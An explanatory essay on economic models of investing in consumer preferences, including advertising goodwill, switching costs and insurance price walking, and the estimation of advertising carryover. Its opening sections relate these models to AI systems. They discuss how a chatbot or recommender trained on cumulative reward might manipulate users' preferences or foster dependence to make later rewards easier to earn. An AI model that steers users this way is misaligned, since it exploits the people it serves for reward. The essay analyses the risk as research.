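# Advertising goodwill and switching costs as models of investing in consumer preferences, and what they suggest about AI systems

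## What does it mean to invest in someone's preferences?

A firm invests in consumer preferences when it gives up profit now so that people will later want its product more or find it harder to leave. Economists have modelled this mainly in two ways. In some models, advertising builds goodwill, a stock of extra demand that shrinks unless the firm keeps spending. In others, a low initial price attracts customers who then face a switching cost, which is the money, effort, learning or comfort they would lose by changing supplier.

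British home and car insurance is a well-documented case. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial regulator, asked insurers how they set their prices, and its *General insurance pricing practices* (2019) describes the answers. New customers typically got a low price, sometimes below the cost of covering them. Firms recovered the loss by charging more at renewal, and many kept raising the price after they had made the money back, which the industry calls price walking. Most firms used "lifetime value" models to estimate, for each customer, the income from a policy, its likely renewals and extras such as add-on cover, minus the costs. This helped them decide how much they could afford to lose on the first sale. The strategy depended on customers staying, and the contract terms made that more likely. Policies usually renewed automatically, and in most cases customers had to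 telephone to stop the renewal, even if they had bought online.

An AI system could in principle face the same trade. Suppose training scores a chatbot or a recommender on the total reward it collects over many interactions with one person, where a reward is a number that stands for something like a click or a thumbs-up. A response that earns slightly less today could raise the total if it left the person easier to please tomorrow. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) makes this point about a system that chooses posts for a user. If the system maximises the sum of rewards, it gains from steering the user towards a state in which later rewards come more easily. The number of steps it optimises over matters, because no recommender can get someone addicted in a single step, but it could over many. Experiments are needed to find out whether trained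 systems do this.

### Stocks, flows and present value

Goodwill is a stock, a quantity measured at a given moment. An insurer's list of customers who will probably renew is also a stock. Advertising spending is a flow, a quantity measured over a period, such as pounds per month. So is the money an insurer forgoes each year on cheap first policies. Spending adds to the stock, which produces a flow of sales. The goodwill equation is little more than a statement of these relationships.

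Such stocks depreciate because people forget advertisements, move house or try something else. The depreciation rate, δ, is the fraction of the stock lost in each period. The retention rate is 1 − δ, so after *t* periods without new spending, a fraction (1 − δ)^*t* of the original stock remains. The half-life, the time it takes to lose half the stock, is ln 2 / −ln(1 − δ) periods.

A pound next year is worth less to a firm than a pound now, if only because the firm could earn interest on a pound it already has. The discount rate, *r*, measures how much less, and multiplying next year's pound by the discount factor, γ = 1/(1 + *r*), gives its value today. The present value of a stream of profits is the sum of each year's profit multiplied by γ once for every year of waiting.

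Take a firm that spends £300 today, on advertising or on a discount, and thereby gains extra demand worth £100 of profit in the first year. Let the extra demand depreciate by 20% a year and let the discount rate be 5%. The profits run £100, £80, £64 and so on, with a half-life of about 3.1 years. In today's money they are £100, £76, £58 and so on. The whole stream has a present value of

£100 × (1 + *r*) / (*r* + δ) = £100 × 1.05 / 0.25 = £420,

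and the firm comes out £120 ahead. With depreciation of 50% a year the same stream would be worth only £191, and the firm would have thrown money away. Doubling the discount rate to 10% does much less damage (£367). At ordinary interest rates, then, the decision turns mostly on how fast the effect fades.

Real depreciation rates vary enormously. Bronnenberg, Dube and Gentzkow (2010), in *The Evolution of Brand Preferences*, estimate that the effect of a year's experience with a grocery brand fades by 2.6% a year, which implies a half-life of about 26 years. The advertising studies they review mostly have effects disappearing within weeks, or at most five or six months. (Their paper uses δ for the fraction that survives, so its δ is 0.974 where the convention above gives 0.026.)

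The factor γ also appears in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. The designer chooses its value. If γ is 0, only the current reward counts, so the £300 outlay brings in £100 and later goodwill makes no difference. If γ is 1, later rewards count in full and the stream in the example is worth £500. By choosing the discount factor, the designer therefore also decides, perhaps without realising it, whether investing in the user could ever be worthwhile.

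### Why people come back

This arithmetic doesn't depend on why the customer returns. Someone who has used the same search engine for ten years may keep using it for several reasons. Long use may have changed their taste, so that they now find the familiar page more pleasant. It may have changed their beliefs, so that they think this engine finds better results because they have seen mostly its results. They may type into whatever box appears out of habit, never considering an alternative. Or they may face switching costs, such as finding the right setting and getting used to another layout.

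(The word "habit" causes some trouble here. When economists write about "habit formation" they often mean that past consumption makes present consumption more enjoyable, which is a change of taste. Here a habit is a choice that someone repeats without making it afresh.)

In the strict sense, a preference is a ranking of the options themselves, with the facts about them and the effort of reaching them held fixed. By that definition, a change in taste is clearly a change in preference, but a change in belief is not. Someone who switches search engines because they now think another one gives better results still wants the same thing, good results. A switching cost doesn't change preferences either, since a customer who would leave if switching were effortless and free already prefers the rival. Habit is harder to classify. If someone would choose differently when made to stop and think, it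 seems wrong to call the habit a preference, but routines can grow into tastes, and at some point the two become hard to tell apart.

Much of the economic literature is looser than this, usually on purpose. Bronnenberg and colleagues explain in a footnote that by "brand preferences" they mean willingness to pay, including the part that comes from learning about a product. That definition is sensible for studying how well an established brand can hold off a newcomer, but less suitable for studying whether a company has changed what people want. The insurance customers, for instance, probably had no special fondness for their insurer. Many were not paying attention, and the practice as the FCA describes it didn't depend on changing anyone's tastes.

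The study of advertising has the same ambiguity. Bagwell's (2003) survey, *The Economic Analysis of Advertising*, sorts a century of work into three views. The persuasive view holds that advertising changes tastes and creates brand loyalty with no real basis. The informative view holds that it informs people about what products exist, where they are sold and at what price. The complementary view holds that tastes stay the same but people enjoy an advertised product more, for example because advertising has made it prestigious. All three can explain why sales rise after a campaign, but the persuasive and informative views lead to opposite conclusions about whether the campaign benefited the public. Bagwell concludes from the evidence that no single view holds in every setting.

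Sales data often cannot show why a household keeps buying the same product. Two households might each buy the same coffee for fifty weeks running, one because it loves the taste and the other because it has never looked at the rest of the shelf, and their receipts would be identical. If a household liked that coffee from the start and would have bought it in week fifty whatever it had drunk in the meantime, there may have been no investment in its preferences at all.

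The FCA faced a version of this problem when it evaluated its own remedy. Since January 2022, insurers have not been allowed to quote a renewing customer more than they would charge an equivalent new one. Chan, Maxwell and colleagues (2025), in *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies*, found that the average gap between what existing and new home insurance customers paid fell from £95.38 to £49.17. They also wanted to know whether leaving had become easier, but they had no direct measure of switching costs, so they used the rate at which customers left. That rate rose among newer customers and fell among long-standing ones. The FCA had expected the fall because customers have less reason to leave once their insurer stops overcharging them. Taken alone, though, the fall could also mean that leaving had become harder for loyal customers.

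Experiments can do better because a researcher can change one thing at a time. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with Google and its smaller rival Bing. Requiring people to actively choose a search engine barely raised Bing's share, so the nuisance of choosing cannot have been what kept most of them with Google. Paying Google users to try Bing had more effect. They came to think better of its quality, and many wanted to keep using it, which suggests that their beliefs about Bing had kept them away. When the researchers made Bing the default, many Google users never switched back, which is consistent with inattention. In the paper's model, which builds on these results, removing all such frictions would double Bing's share. Much of the apparent preference for Google in usage statistics is evidently due to these frictions.

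Why customers return also affects how long the stock lasts. A customer can lose a mistaken belief by using a rival product for a month. Regulators can reduce switching costs, but they probably can't remove a customer's taste for a product. The FCA, for example, reduced switching costs by requiring insurers to let customers cancel automatic renewal through the same channel they had bought through.

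### The company and the system it trains

In insurance, the investor is clearly the insurer, but with AI it could be either the company or the trained system. The company has shareholders, plans and a budget, and can decide to lose money on users this year. The system's behaviour comes from a process that favours whatever scored well in training, and its time horizon may differ from the company's.

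A company can plan further ahead than the AI system it trains, as work at Meta shows. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot partly on the predicted chance that a user would put a heart emoji on a reply. They chose hearts in part because hearts were associated with retention: a first-day heart rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8% better odds that the user would still be active in days 8 to 14. Meta was therefore thinking at least two weeks ahead. In a live test, the most strongly trained version drew 28% more hearts. But the reward applies to one reply at a time and doesn't credit the system for giving up a heart now to get two later, so if this is an investment in users, the investor is Meta rather than the chatbot.

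An AI system can also be rewarded for effects that arrive days later. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict what users of Ash, a mental health chatbot, would do next based on the conversation so far, including whether they would come back within a given number of days. They then trained the chatbot to prefer replies that scored well on a weighted mix of 26 such predictions, including signs of insight and appreciation. In simulated conversations, aiming for return alone achieved much less than the mix did. In a three-week live test with about 6,700 users in each group, the mix raised the share of users who returned after a week by 2.60 percentage points. The result doesn't show why they returned. They may have come back because the chatbot had become more helpful,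 which wouldn't require any change in their preferences.

There is some disagreement about how common such rewards are. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) states that existing reinforcement learning for language models takes only immediate preferences into account. Ash shows that this is too sweeping, though it may well describe the usual practice. Such rewards are better established in recommender systems, where *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) lists more than a dozen earlier methods that optimise cumulative reward or predict a user's return.

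### Incentive, intention and effect

A reward that depends on future outcomes may create a control incentive, meaning that the system could change its reward by influencing some variable, such as a user's opinions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines this exactly. Suppose a system already behaves optimally, and the user's opinions alone were changed to what they would have been had the system made some other decision. If this would change the expected reward for every optimal way of behaving, the system has a control incentive on those opinions. A causal diagram is enough to tell where such an incentive is possible, because there must be a path from the system's decision to the opinions and on to the reward. A recommender rewarded for clicks has such a path, since posts affect opinions and opinions affect clicks. The paper suggests breaking the path by instead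 rewarding the clicks that a model of the user's *original* opinions would predict.

An incentive in this sense is a property of the objective and its environment, and the diagram does not show how strong it is. The incentive predicts behaviour only for a system that is good enough at getting reward. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) acknowledge this in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, where they call such predictions imperfect. A real system may never discover that influencing users increases its reward, because it had too little data or training, or because it settled on another strategy that worked well enough.

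Intention requires more. Carroll and colleagues use the word only when a system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects an objective, and they say explicitly that this implies nothing about a mind or moral status. The insurers clearly qualify, since their lifetime value models were the plan. A trained network has no such document to inspect, but one possible test is to change the circumstances and see whether the system adjusts its behaviour to keep its influence over the person.

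A system can also influence preferences without having an incentive to. Everitt and colleagues' definition of a control incentive deliberately excludes side effects, so a system may alter a user's opinions every time it acts and still have no control incentive on them. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports that relationship-seeking AI can create demand for future AI companionship. It also notes that typical training relies on preferences collected in single interactions, so chatbots may already be creating this demand without any incentive to change what users want later. Because tastes drift anyway, detecting such influence requires comparing people's preferences with what they would otherwise have become. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes measuring the difference against a baseline system, but notes that the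 appropriate baseline depends on culture and on a person's stage of development.

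## How does the goodwill model decide how much to spend on future demand?

Most firms have to choose how much to invest in future demand, not just whether to invest a fixed sum such as £300. In 1954, the American economists Robert Dorfman and Peter Steiner published the best-known early rule for choosing an amount. Their rule ignores the future because it assumes a monopolist whose choices of price and quantity of advertising affect only its sales in the same period.

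Suppose that a 1% rise in price would cut sales by 2%, and that 1% more advertising would raise them by 0.1%. Economists call these figures elasticities, so the price elasticity is 2 and the advertising elasticity is 0.1. A monopolist facing a price elasticity of 2 does best by charging twice what it costs to make one more unit, which means that half of each extra pound of sales is profit. Another pound of advertising therefore pays for itself only if it brings in at least £2 of sales. As the firm advertises more, each pound brings in less, and it should stop when the last one brings in exactly £2. At that point

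advertising spending / sales = advertising elasticity / price elasticity = 0.1 / 2 = 5%.

In this model, firms whose customers pay little attention to price advertise heavily, because each extra sale earns them more. So when an industry has both heavy advertising and high margins, the advertising need not have caused the margins.

### Goodwill as capital

In 1962 Marc Nerlove and Kenneth Arrow extended this rule to advertising that also affects later sales. They treated a campaign like a machine that a firm pays for once and uses until it wears out. Their model is still a standard in quantitative marketing, according to *Assessing the effect of advertising expenditures upon sales* (2018).

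An advertisement might go on working after it has run for several reasons, some of which Grabowski (1977), in *The Effects of Advertising on Intraindustry Shifts in Demand*, lists. People may need repeated exposure before they overcome their inertia. Buyers may copy one another, parents may pass brands on to their children, and old magazines lie around. Many of the people who see an advertisement also aren't shopping for the product yet. The model puts all these effects into one number, the stock of goodwill *K*. It changes according to

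*K*′ = *z*/β − δ*K*.

A firm with goodwill *K* spends *z* on advertising. Each unit of goodwill costs β, so the firm gains *z*/β units, while it loses a fraction δ of the goodwill it already has. Goodwill therefore changes at the rate *K*′ = *z*/β − δ*K*. The firm earns a profit of π(*K*) before advertising costs, and it chooses *z* over time to maximize the present value of π(*K*) − *z*.

To find the best stock, imagine that the firm buys one extra unit of goodwill now and returns to its old course one period later. The extra unit costs β. Next period it earns π′(*K*), the additional profit from one more unit of goodwill. The firm can then also buy 1 − δ fewer units than it had planned, because that much of the extra unit is left, and this saves it β(1 − δ). Both gains arrive a period late, so the firm breaks even when

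β = [π′(*K*) + β(1 − δ)] / (1 + *r*).

Multiplying out gives the condition for the optimal stock, *K*∗:

π′(*K*∗) = β(*r* + δ).

The right-hand side is the cost of holding a unit of goodwill for one period. The firm forgoes β*r* in interest on the money tied up and pays βδ to replace what wears away. If another unit would earn more than this cost, the firm should buy it. If even the first unit would earn less, the firm shouldn't advertise at all. At 5% interest and 20% depreciation, goodwill that cost £300 costs £75 a year to hold. In the earlier example it earned £100 in its first year, so the firm should buy it and keep buying until a further £300 would earn only £75.

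This reasoning also applies outside advertising. Artzrouni and Cassagnard (2010), in *The Discrete Nerlove-Arrow Model*, note that economists have applied the same model to people's skills, their health and goods that firms lease out. An AI system whose reward depended on a user's later behaviour would face a similar condition.

Grabowski restates the condition in terms that a firm could hope to measure. If the firm also sets its price optimally,

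goodwill / sales = goodwill elasticity / [price elasticity × (*r* + δ)].

Here goodwill is valued at what it would cost to buy, and the goodwill elasticity is the percentage by which sales rise when goodwill rises by 1%. Suppose again that the elasticities are 0.1 for goodwill and 2 for price, with 5% interest and 20% depreciation a year. The firm should own goodwill worth 20% of a year's sales. A fifth of that depreciates each year, so the firm spends 4% of its sales on advertising to replace it. Dorfman and Steiner's rule gave 5%, and the goodwill model would too if the interest rate were zero.

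Calculus leads to the same condition and also shows how the firm should get to *K*∗. For a firm that expects to go on for ever, replacing *z* with β(*K*′ + δ*K*) and integrating by parts turns the present value of its profits into

β*K*(0) + ∫ e^(−*rt*) [π(*K*) − β(*r* + δ)*K*] d*t*.

The first term is the value of the firm's starting goodwill, which it can't change. The bracket depends only on the current stock, so the same stock, *K*∗, maximises it at every date, whatever the firm has done before. A firm with too little goodwill should therefore buy the whole shortfall at once. A firm with too much can't sell the excess, so it should stop advertising until its goodwill falls to *K*∗. After that, either firm spends βδ*K*∗ per period to stay there.

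### A worked example

Artzrouni and Cassagnard solve the model for a firm that plans in separate periods and knows when it will stop. In their example the payoff from goodwill is *K*^0.55, so doubling the stock raises the payoff by about 46%. A unit of goodwill costs 0.4, the firm loses 30% of its stock each period, and it discounts at 25%. The optimal stock satisfies

0.55 × *K*^(−0.45) = 0.4 × (0.25 + 0.30) = 0.22,

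which gives *K*∗ = 7.66. Upkeep costs 0.4 × 0.3 × 7.66 = 0.92 per period, out of a payoff of 3.06.

Spending in one period adds to goodwill in the next. If the firm starts with goodwill of 3 and has eight periods, its best plan is as follows:

| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodwill | 3.00 | 7.66 | 7.66 | 7.66 | 7.66 | 6.36 | 4.45 | 3.12 |
| Spending | 2.22 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

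The firm makes one large outlay to build goodwill, spends enough to maintain it for a while, and then lets it run down, because a unit bought near the end has too little time to earn back its price. Economists call the maintained level a turnpike, after the fast road that is worth a detour only on a long journey. With just three periods, reaching that level isn't worthwhile, so the firm should spend 0.68 once, which raises its goodwill to 3.80, and then spend nothing.

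The run-down at the end also depends on the assumption that leftover goodwill is worthless. A firm that could sell its brand would have a reason to keep advertising longer. *Recent Developments in Dynamic Advertising Research* (Huang, Leng and Liang, 2012) describes a version of the model in which the firm's final position has such a salvage value.

The firm loses little by spending somewhat more or less than the best amount. When Artzrouni and Cassagnard raised every outlay in the eight-period plan by 30%, the firm still earned 99.1% of the maximum payoff, and when they cut every outlay by 30%, it earned 98.8%. Random errors within the same range almost never cost more than 1%. These losses are small because profit is nearly flat close to its maximum. But the percentages slightly understate the effect of the errors, because the firm starts with some goodwill and would earn about 76% of the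 maximum without advertising at all. Measured against what advertising adds, the 30% errors still lose only 4% or 5%.

Economists can learn little from a firm's profits about whether it is following the rule. Grabowski instead estimated how advertising had affected market shares in five industries during the 1960s, and used the estimates to calculate how much firms should have spent. Cigarette, soft drink and cereal firms had spent close to the calculated amount. In gasoline, he found no significant effect of advertising.

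### When goodwill lasts

Slower depreciation changes the budget a great deal. As an extreme case, the table applies Bronnenberg and colleagues' figure of 2.6% a year, for experience with a grocery brand, to the same example. It also includes a more patient firm. The first outlay is what a firm with goodwill of 3 that expects to operate indefinitely would spend to reach *K*∗.

| Depreciation rate | Discount rate | *K*∗ | First outlay | Upkeep per period |
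|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 25% | 7.66 | 2.2 | 0.92 |
| 2.6% | 25% | 35.5 | 13.0 | 0.37 |
| 30% | 5% | 20.9 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 2.6% | 5% | 623 | 248 | 6.5 |

At a discount rate of 25%, a firm whose goodwill is durable spends almost six times as much at the start as one whose goodwill fades quickly, and less than half as much on upkeep. Its first outlay equals about 35 periods of upkeep, compared with between two and three for the other firm. Ten years later, its accounts would show very little advertising, even though much of its demand would still depend on what it spent at the start.

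The firm should build its goodwill up to 35.5 and hold it there only if its horizon is at least 15 periods. If its horizon is eight periods, its best plan is to advertise just once, raising goodwill to about 24.5.

Building a large stock of goodwill also takes patience. At a discount rate of 25%, depreciation accounts for more than half the cost of holding goodwill if it depreciates by 30%, but discounting accounts for nine-tenths of the cost if it depreciates by 2.6%. Lowering the discount rate to 5% therefore multiplies *K*∗ by less than three in the first case and by almost 18 in the second. The rule of thumb that interest matters less than depreciation holds only when goodwill fades reasonably fast.

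### Limited markets

The last row of the table, where the firm increases its goodwill two-hundredfold, is hard to believe. The increase is so large because the formula assumes a payoff of *K*^0.55, which grows without limit as *K* grows, while real firms run out of customers.

Vidale and Wolfe had published a model with a limited market in 1957, five years before Nerlove and Arrow. The difference, as Tapiero (1975), in *Random Walk Models of Advertising, Their Diffusion Approximation, and Hypothesis Testing*, explains it, is that Nerlove and Arrow treat the market as potentially infinite, whereas Vidale and Wolfe's advertising works only on the part of it that the firm hasn't yet won. If *x* is the firm's share of the market and *u* its advertising,

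*x*′ = *au*(1 − *x*) − *bx*,

where *a* measures how well advertising works and *b* how fast customers drift away. To hold a share of *x*, the firm has to spend *bx* / [*a*(1 − *x*)]. Measure money so that the whole market is worth 1 per period, and let *a* be 4 and *b* be 1. Holding half the market then costs 0.25, holding 80% costs 1, and holding 90% costs 2.25, which is more than the market is worth.

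In Nerlove and Arrow's model, the cost of upkeep rises only in proportion to the stock of goodwill, so the firm will stop adding to it only if each extra unit eventually earns less. Artzrouni and Cassagnard show that if every unit earns the same amount, the firm should buy without limit when that amount exceeds β(*r* + δ) and buy none when it is lower. Vidale and Wolfe's firm would stop well short of the whole market even if each new customer were worth as much as the last, and with the numbers above and no discounting, it would stop at half.

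The firm moves gradually toward its target if advertising becomes less efficient when the firm does a lot of it at once. Saturation alone doesn't prevent it from moving as fast as possible. In a 1983 model by Suresh Sethi, doubling the intensity of advertising, *u*, quadruples its cost, and new sales are proportional to *u*√(1 − *x*), where *x* is the firm's market share. The best plan is to keep *u* proportional to √(1 − *x*), so the firm advertises less as its share grows. *Solving Models of Economic Dynamics with Ridgeless Kernel Regressions* (2024) solves another model with a limited market and diminishing returns to spending. In that model, only one path leads to the single long-run market share, and all other paths eventually move away from it. In *The Generalized Sethi Advertising Model*, Sethi has since proposed a version of his model that contains several of the standard models as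 special cases.

### Bursts of advertising

All these models assume that each extra pound of advertising achieves no more than the one before. Many managers believe this is wrong for small amounts, because a campaign has to reach a certain size before anyone notices it. If they are right, a graph of response against spending is S-shaped, getting steeper at first and flattening later.

With a response like this, spending evenly can be a mistake. Sasieni showed in *Optimal Advertising Expenditure* (1971) that wherever returns are increasing, a firm does better by alternating between a lower and a higher level of spending than by staying in between. Ideally it would switch infinitely fast, but that is impossible, so Sasieni recommends a cycle of short spells at each level, which marketers call pulsing.

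*Pulsing Policies for Aggregate Advertising Models* (Feinberg, 1992) gives a numerical example using Vidale and Wolfe's model with an S-shaped response. The best constant budget is 0.351, which gives the firm 56% of the market and a profit of 0.210. A firm that could switch its advertising on and off infinitely fast would instead spend 0.5625 for four-ninths of the time and nothing for the rest, or 0.25 on average. It would win only 50% of the market, but its profit would be 0.250, or 19% higher.

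Feinberg's main contribution was to explain why real campaigns come in bursts of noticeable length. He assumed that people respond to a weighted average of recent advertising, in which older advertisements count for less. If the firm switches between the two spending levels too fast, the average hardly moves, and the effect is about the same as constant advertising. If it switches too slowly, it loses some of the advantage of mixing the two levels. The best cycle length is in between, and is longer when the average adjusts more slowly. In his simulations, if the adjustment was slow enough, constant spending appeared to be best.

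It isn't clear how often this applies. Vakratsas, Feinberg, Bass and colleagues (2004), in *The Shape of Advertising Response Functions Revisited*, note that managers often believe in thresholds but evidence for them has been limited. They suggest that firms find an effective range early on by trial and error and then stay within it. The firms' sales records would then contain hardly any of the tiny campaigns that could reveal a threshold. This is plausible, but it also makes the belief in thresholds hard to refute with ordinary sales data.

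### Uncertainty, delay and rivals

In Nerlove and Arrow's model, the firm knows exactly how much goodwill its advertising will produce. Tapiero made goodwill random in his 1975 paper. In any short interval, the firm's chance of gaining a unit of goodwill depends on its advertising, and its chance of losing one is proportional to its stock. Average goodwill still follows a Nerlove-Arrow equation, so a firm that cared only about that average would make the same decisions as before. Uncertainty matters only because firms care about profits and perhaps about risk. In *Optimum Advertising and Goodwill under Uncertainty* (1978), Tapiero describes advertising as a "risky investment", in which a firm gives up a known sum now for uncertain profits later. A firm should advertise less if it dislikes risk and more if it likes risk.

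Actual managers may not behave this way. Kolsarici et al. (2020) studied eight brands of hybrid car, beer and yogurt, and found that managers departed from the profit-maximising budget by spending in proportion to their uncertainty about how well their advertising worked. We would expect a cautious firm in Tapiero's model to do roughly the opposite. Perhaps some managers were advertising partly to find out whether it worked, which would be a sensible reason to spend more when they knew less.

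The model also assumes, for simplicity, that goodwill responds as soon as the firm spends. *Optimal control in linear stochastic advertising models with memory* (2021) calls this a shortcoming that has prompted many modifications. In *Optimal Control in Infinite Dimensional Spaces and Economic Modeling* (2025), for example, the growth of goodwill depends on current advertising and on advertising over a stretch of the past. Delay makes goodwill more expensive because the firm pays now and waits longer for the return. In the example with 30% depreciation, one extra period of delay raises the required earnings from 0.22 to 0.275 per unit and lowers *K*∗ from 7.66 to 4.67.

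The timing of the return can also move spending from early in the plan to late. *The stochastic goodwill problem* (Marinelli, 2003) considers a firm that is preparing to launch a product and cares about how much goodwill it will have on launch day. Goodwill bought early will partly have worn away by then, so the firm has a reason to concentrate spending near the end of the plan, when Artzrouni and Cassagnard's firm has already stopped.

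The model's most serious omission may be competition. Grabowski notes that economists have adapted the rule to markets with a few large firms by changing the elasticity, so that it measures how advertising affects sales after rivals have responded. If rivals respond by advertising more, the firm gains less from each pound it spends. This change keeps the model's structure but assumes that rivals always respond in the same way.

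*Advertising dynamics and competitive advantage* (Doraszelski and Markovich, 2007) models two competing firms that each plan their advertising based on both firms' goodwill, which rises and falls partly by chance. The firms start out identical, and in most earlier models of this kind they would end up equal. Here they do so only if the market is large or advertising is cheap. If the market is small or advertising is expensive, the firm that falls behind has little to gain from catching up and may stop advertising, which leaves one large firm and one small one. So goodwill can be valuable partly because it discourages a rival from building its own, a benefit that π(*K*) for a single firm doesn't include.

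This changes the likely effect of restricting advertising. Making goodwill more expensive lowers *K*∗ for a single firm, but when there are two firms, Doraszelski and Markovich find that a restriction or ban can help one dominate, because reaching consumers becomes more expensive and the smaller firm gives up. They point to earlier studies of cigarettes and beer, in which sales became concentrated among fewer firms after governments regulated advertising.

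## How quickly does the effect of advertising fade?

A firm can use the goodwill model to set its budget only if it knows the depreciation rate, δ. Nobody can observe goodwill directly, so economists infer its depreciation from sales. They usually assume that sales depend on current and past advertising, and that an advertisement counts for less the older it is:

*S*ₜ = *a* + *b*[*A*ₜ + (1 − δ)*A*ₜ₋₁ + (1 − δ)²*A*ₜ₋₂ + …] + *e*ₜ.

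Here *S*ₜ is sales and *A*ₜ is advertising in period *t*. The constant *a* is what the firm would sell without advertising, the coefficient *b* is the immediate increase in sales from one unit of advertising, and *e*ₜ is all other influences on sales. The term in brackets is the stock of goodwill.

Estimating this equation directly would take a very long record of advertising. In 1954 the Dutch economist Leendert Koyck found a way round the problem. Write the same equation for the previous period, multiply it by 1 − δ, and subtract it from the first. All the past advertising cancels, which leaves

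*S*ₜ = δ*a* + (1 − δ)*S*ₜ₋₁ + *bA*ₜ + [*e*ₜ − (1 − δ)*e*ₜ₋₁].

Last period's sales now capture the effect of all earlier advertising, so a researcher needs only to regress sales on current advertising and last period's sales. The coefficient on last period's sales estimates the retention rate. If it is 0.6 in annual data, goodwill depreciates by 40% a year. The estimate also determines the total effect of advertising, because one unit adds *b* to sales immediately and *b*/δ eventually. With a retention rate of 0.5, the total effect is twice the immediate effect, and with 0.9 it is ten times.

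### When sales persist for other reasons

But sales may resemble last period's sales for reasons unrelated to advertising. For example, two soap makers might run advertisements that have no lasting effect. One sells about 200,000 bars every year because its soap is better, and the other sells about 100,000. Across the two firms, last year's sales predict this year's almost perfectly, so the coefficient on last year's sales will be close to 1. A researcher who trusts the Koyck equation will conclude that goodwill hardly depreciates.

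The usual remedy is to let each firm have its own *a*. Landes and Rosenfield did this in 1994 with data on 417 firms from 1982 to 1986, and, as Bagwell reports, they found that the standard method had made advertising look too durable. (Five years is a short record, and in short records this remedy tends to push the estimated retention rate too low, so the truth may lie somewhere between the two sets of estimates.)

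Repeat buying is harder to deal with. Suppose an advertisement persuades someone to try a brand of coffee, and they soon forget the advertisement but keep buying the coffee because they like it. The coefficient rightly includes the advertisement's lasting effect on sales, but that effect lasts because of the person's experience with the coffee. Economists call this state dependence, meaning that having chosen a product before changes the chance of choosing it again. *Untangling the Effects of Purchase Reinforcement and Advertising Carryover* estimates the two effects separately in several product categories, and finds that in monthly and two-monthly data, experience with a brand affected its market share more than remembered advertising did.

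Researchers still interpret persistence in sales as carryover from advertising. *How Search Engine Advertising Affects Sales over Time* (2020) does this for search advertising and reports a coefficient of 0.695 on lagged sales, which is larger than earlier estimates for newspapers, radio and television. Some of that persistence could equally come from satisfied customers returning to the same online shop.

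### From years to months

The early estimates that Bagwell collects suggested that goodwill was fairly durable. Palda, Peles and Telser, writing between 1962 and 1971, found that firms in certain industries lost between 15% and 50% of their goodwill a year. Lambin (1976) studied 107 brands in eight Western European countries and found an average loss of about 50% a year, with wide variation between product groups. Brown (1978) estimated the annual loss at about 60% for cigarette brands. Thomas (1989), who allowed for differences in quality between brands, estimated it at 80% or more for cigarettes and soft drinks.

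In 1976, Clarke identified another problem with many of the early studies. They used annual data to measure something that happens within a year, which makes the effects of advertising look longer-lasting than they are. Economists call this data-interval bias.

Suppose that an advertisement loses 30% of its effect each month. Its half-life is then just under two months, and after a year little more than 1% of the effect remains. If the firm advertises steadily all year, about 81% of the effect falls in the same calendar year and 19% in the next, mostly from advertisements run late in the year. A researcher who has only annual totals will find that the second year's effect is 23% of the first year's. If the researcher treats this as an annual retention rate, the estimated half-life will be almost six months, about three times the true figure.

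According to *Recovering Measures of Advertising Carryover from Aggregate Data*, the bias arises because annual totals don't show when the advertisements ran. Researchers have to assume the dates, so the firm's scheduling affects the estimate. *Optimal Data Interval for Estimating Advertising Response* concludes that the right interval depends on when people are exposed to advertisements, whereas earlier researchers had assumed it was the time between purchases. It also finds that using even finer data does no harm.

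Clarke relied on studies with shorter intervals and concluded that the effect of advertising on sales lasts between 3 and 15 months. Ashley, Granger and Schmalensee (1980) summarise his survey more strongly, saying that 95% to 100% of the response to a permanent increase in advertising occurs within a year. Leone's 1995 survey, *Generalizing What Is Known About Temporal Aggregation and Advertising Carryover*, corrects for the bias and puts the typical duration at six to nine months.

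### Television advertising for 288 brands

A brief effect could still be worth paying for if it were large. In *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability*, Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman (2021) looked for such effects in 288 of the 500 best-selling brands in a database of American stores. They had weekly sales for 12,671 stores from 2010 to 2014, and estimates of how many households in each local television market had seen each advertisement.

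Firms advertise where and when they expect to sell, so advertising and sales can rise together even if the advertising does nothing. To address this problem, the researchers relied on how airtime is sold on American television. Advertisers buy as much as 80% of it well in advance, and agencies often buy in bulk for many clients. The rest may be cheap in one city and unavailable in another, or bundled with slots the advertiser didn't much want. This makes precise targeting difficult. The researchers argued that once they had allowed for each store's usual sales, the season, the month and prices, the remaining variation in when and where an advertisement ran was close to accidental.

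The median estimate of a brand's long-run advertising elasticity, which counts later sales as well as immediate ones, was 0.014, and the mean was 0.023. A brand that doubled its advertising could therefore expect to sell 1% or 2% more. Two thirds of the estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero, and 7% were negative and statistically significant. Reviews of earlier published studies had reported averages above 0.15.

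Without the controls for store, season and month, the median would have been 0.030, about twice as high. The researchers also compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a border between television markets, where people presumably have similar tastes but see different amounts of advertising, and got nearly the same results. Noisy data don't seem to explain the low median either, since it was even lower, at 0.0085, among the 157 brands with the most precise estimates.

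More than 80% of these brands lost money on a typical week's advertising, at any profit margin from 20% to 40% of the retail price. At a 30% margin, the median return on a week's advertising was −88%, meaning that each dollar spent earned about 12 cents. About a third of the brands were better off with their whole advertising schedule than with no advertising. Under Dorfman and Steiner's rule, a firm with an advertising elasticity of 0.014 and a 30% margin should spend about 0.4% of its sales on advertising, but the median brand spent 2.8%.

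It is odd that so many firms would make the same expensive mistake. Shapiro and colleagues suggest that managers may fear for their jobs if they admit that their campaigns are unprofitable, or may believe published estimates that are too high. Their conversations with managers suggested that both play a part.

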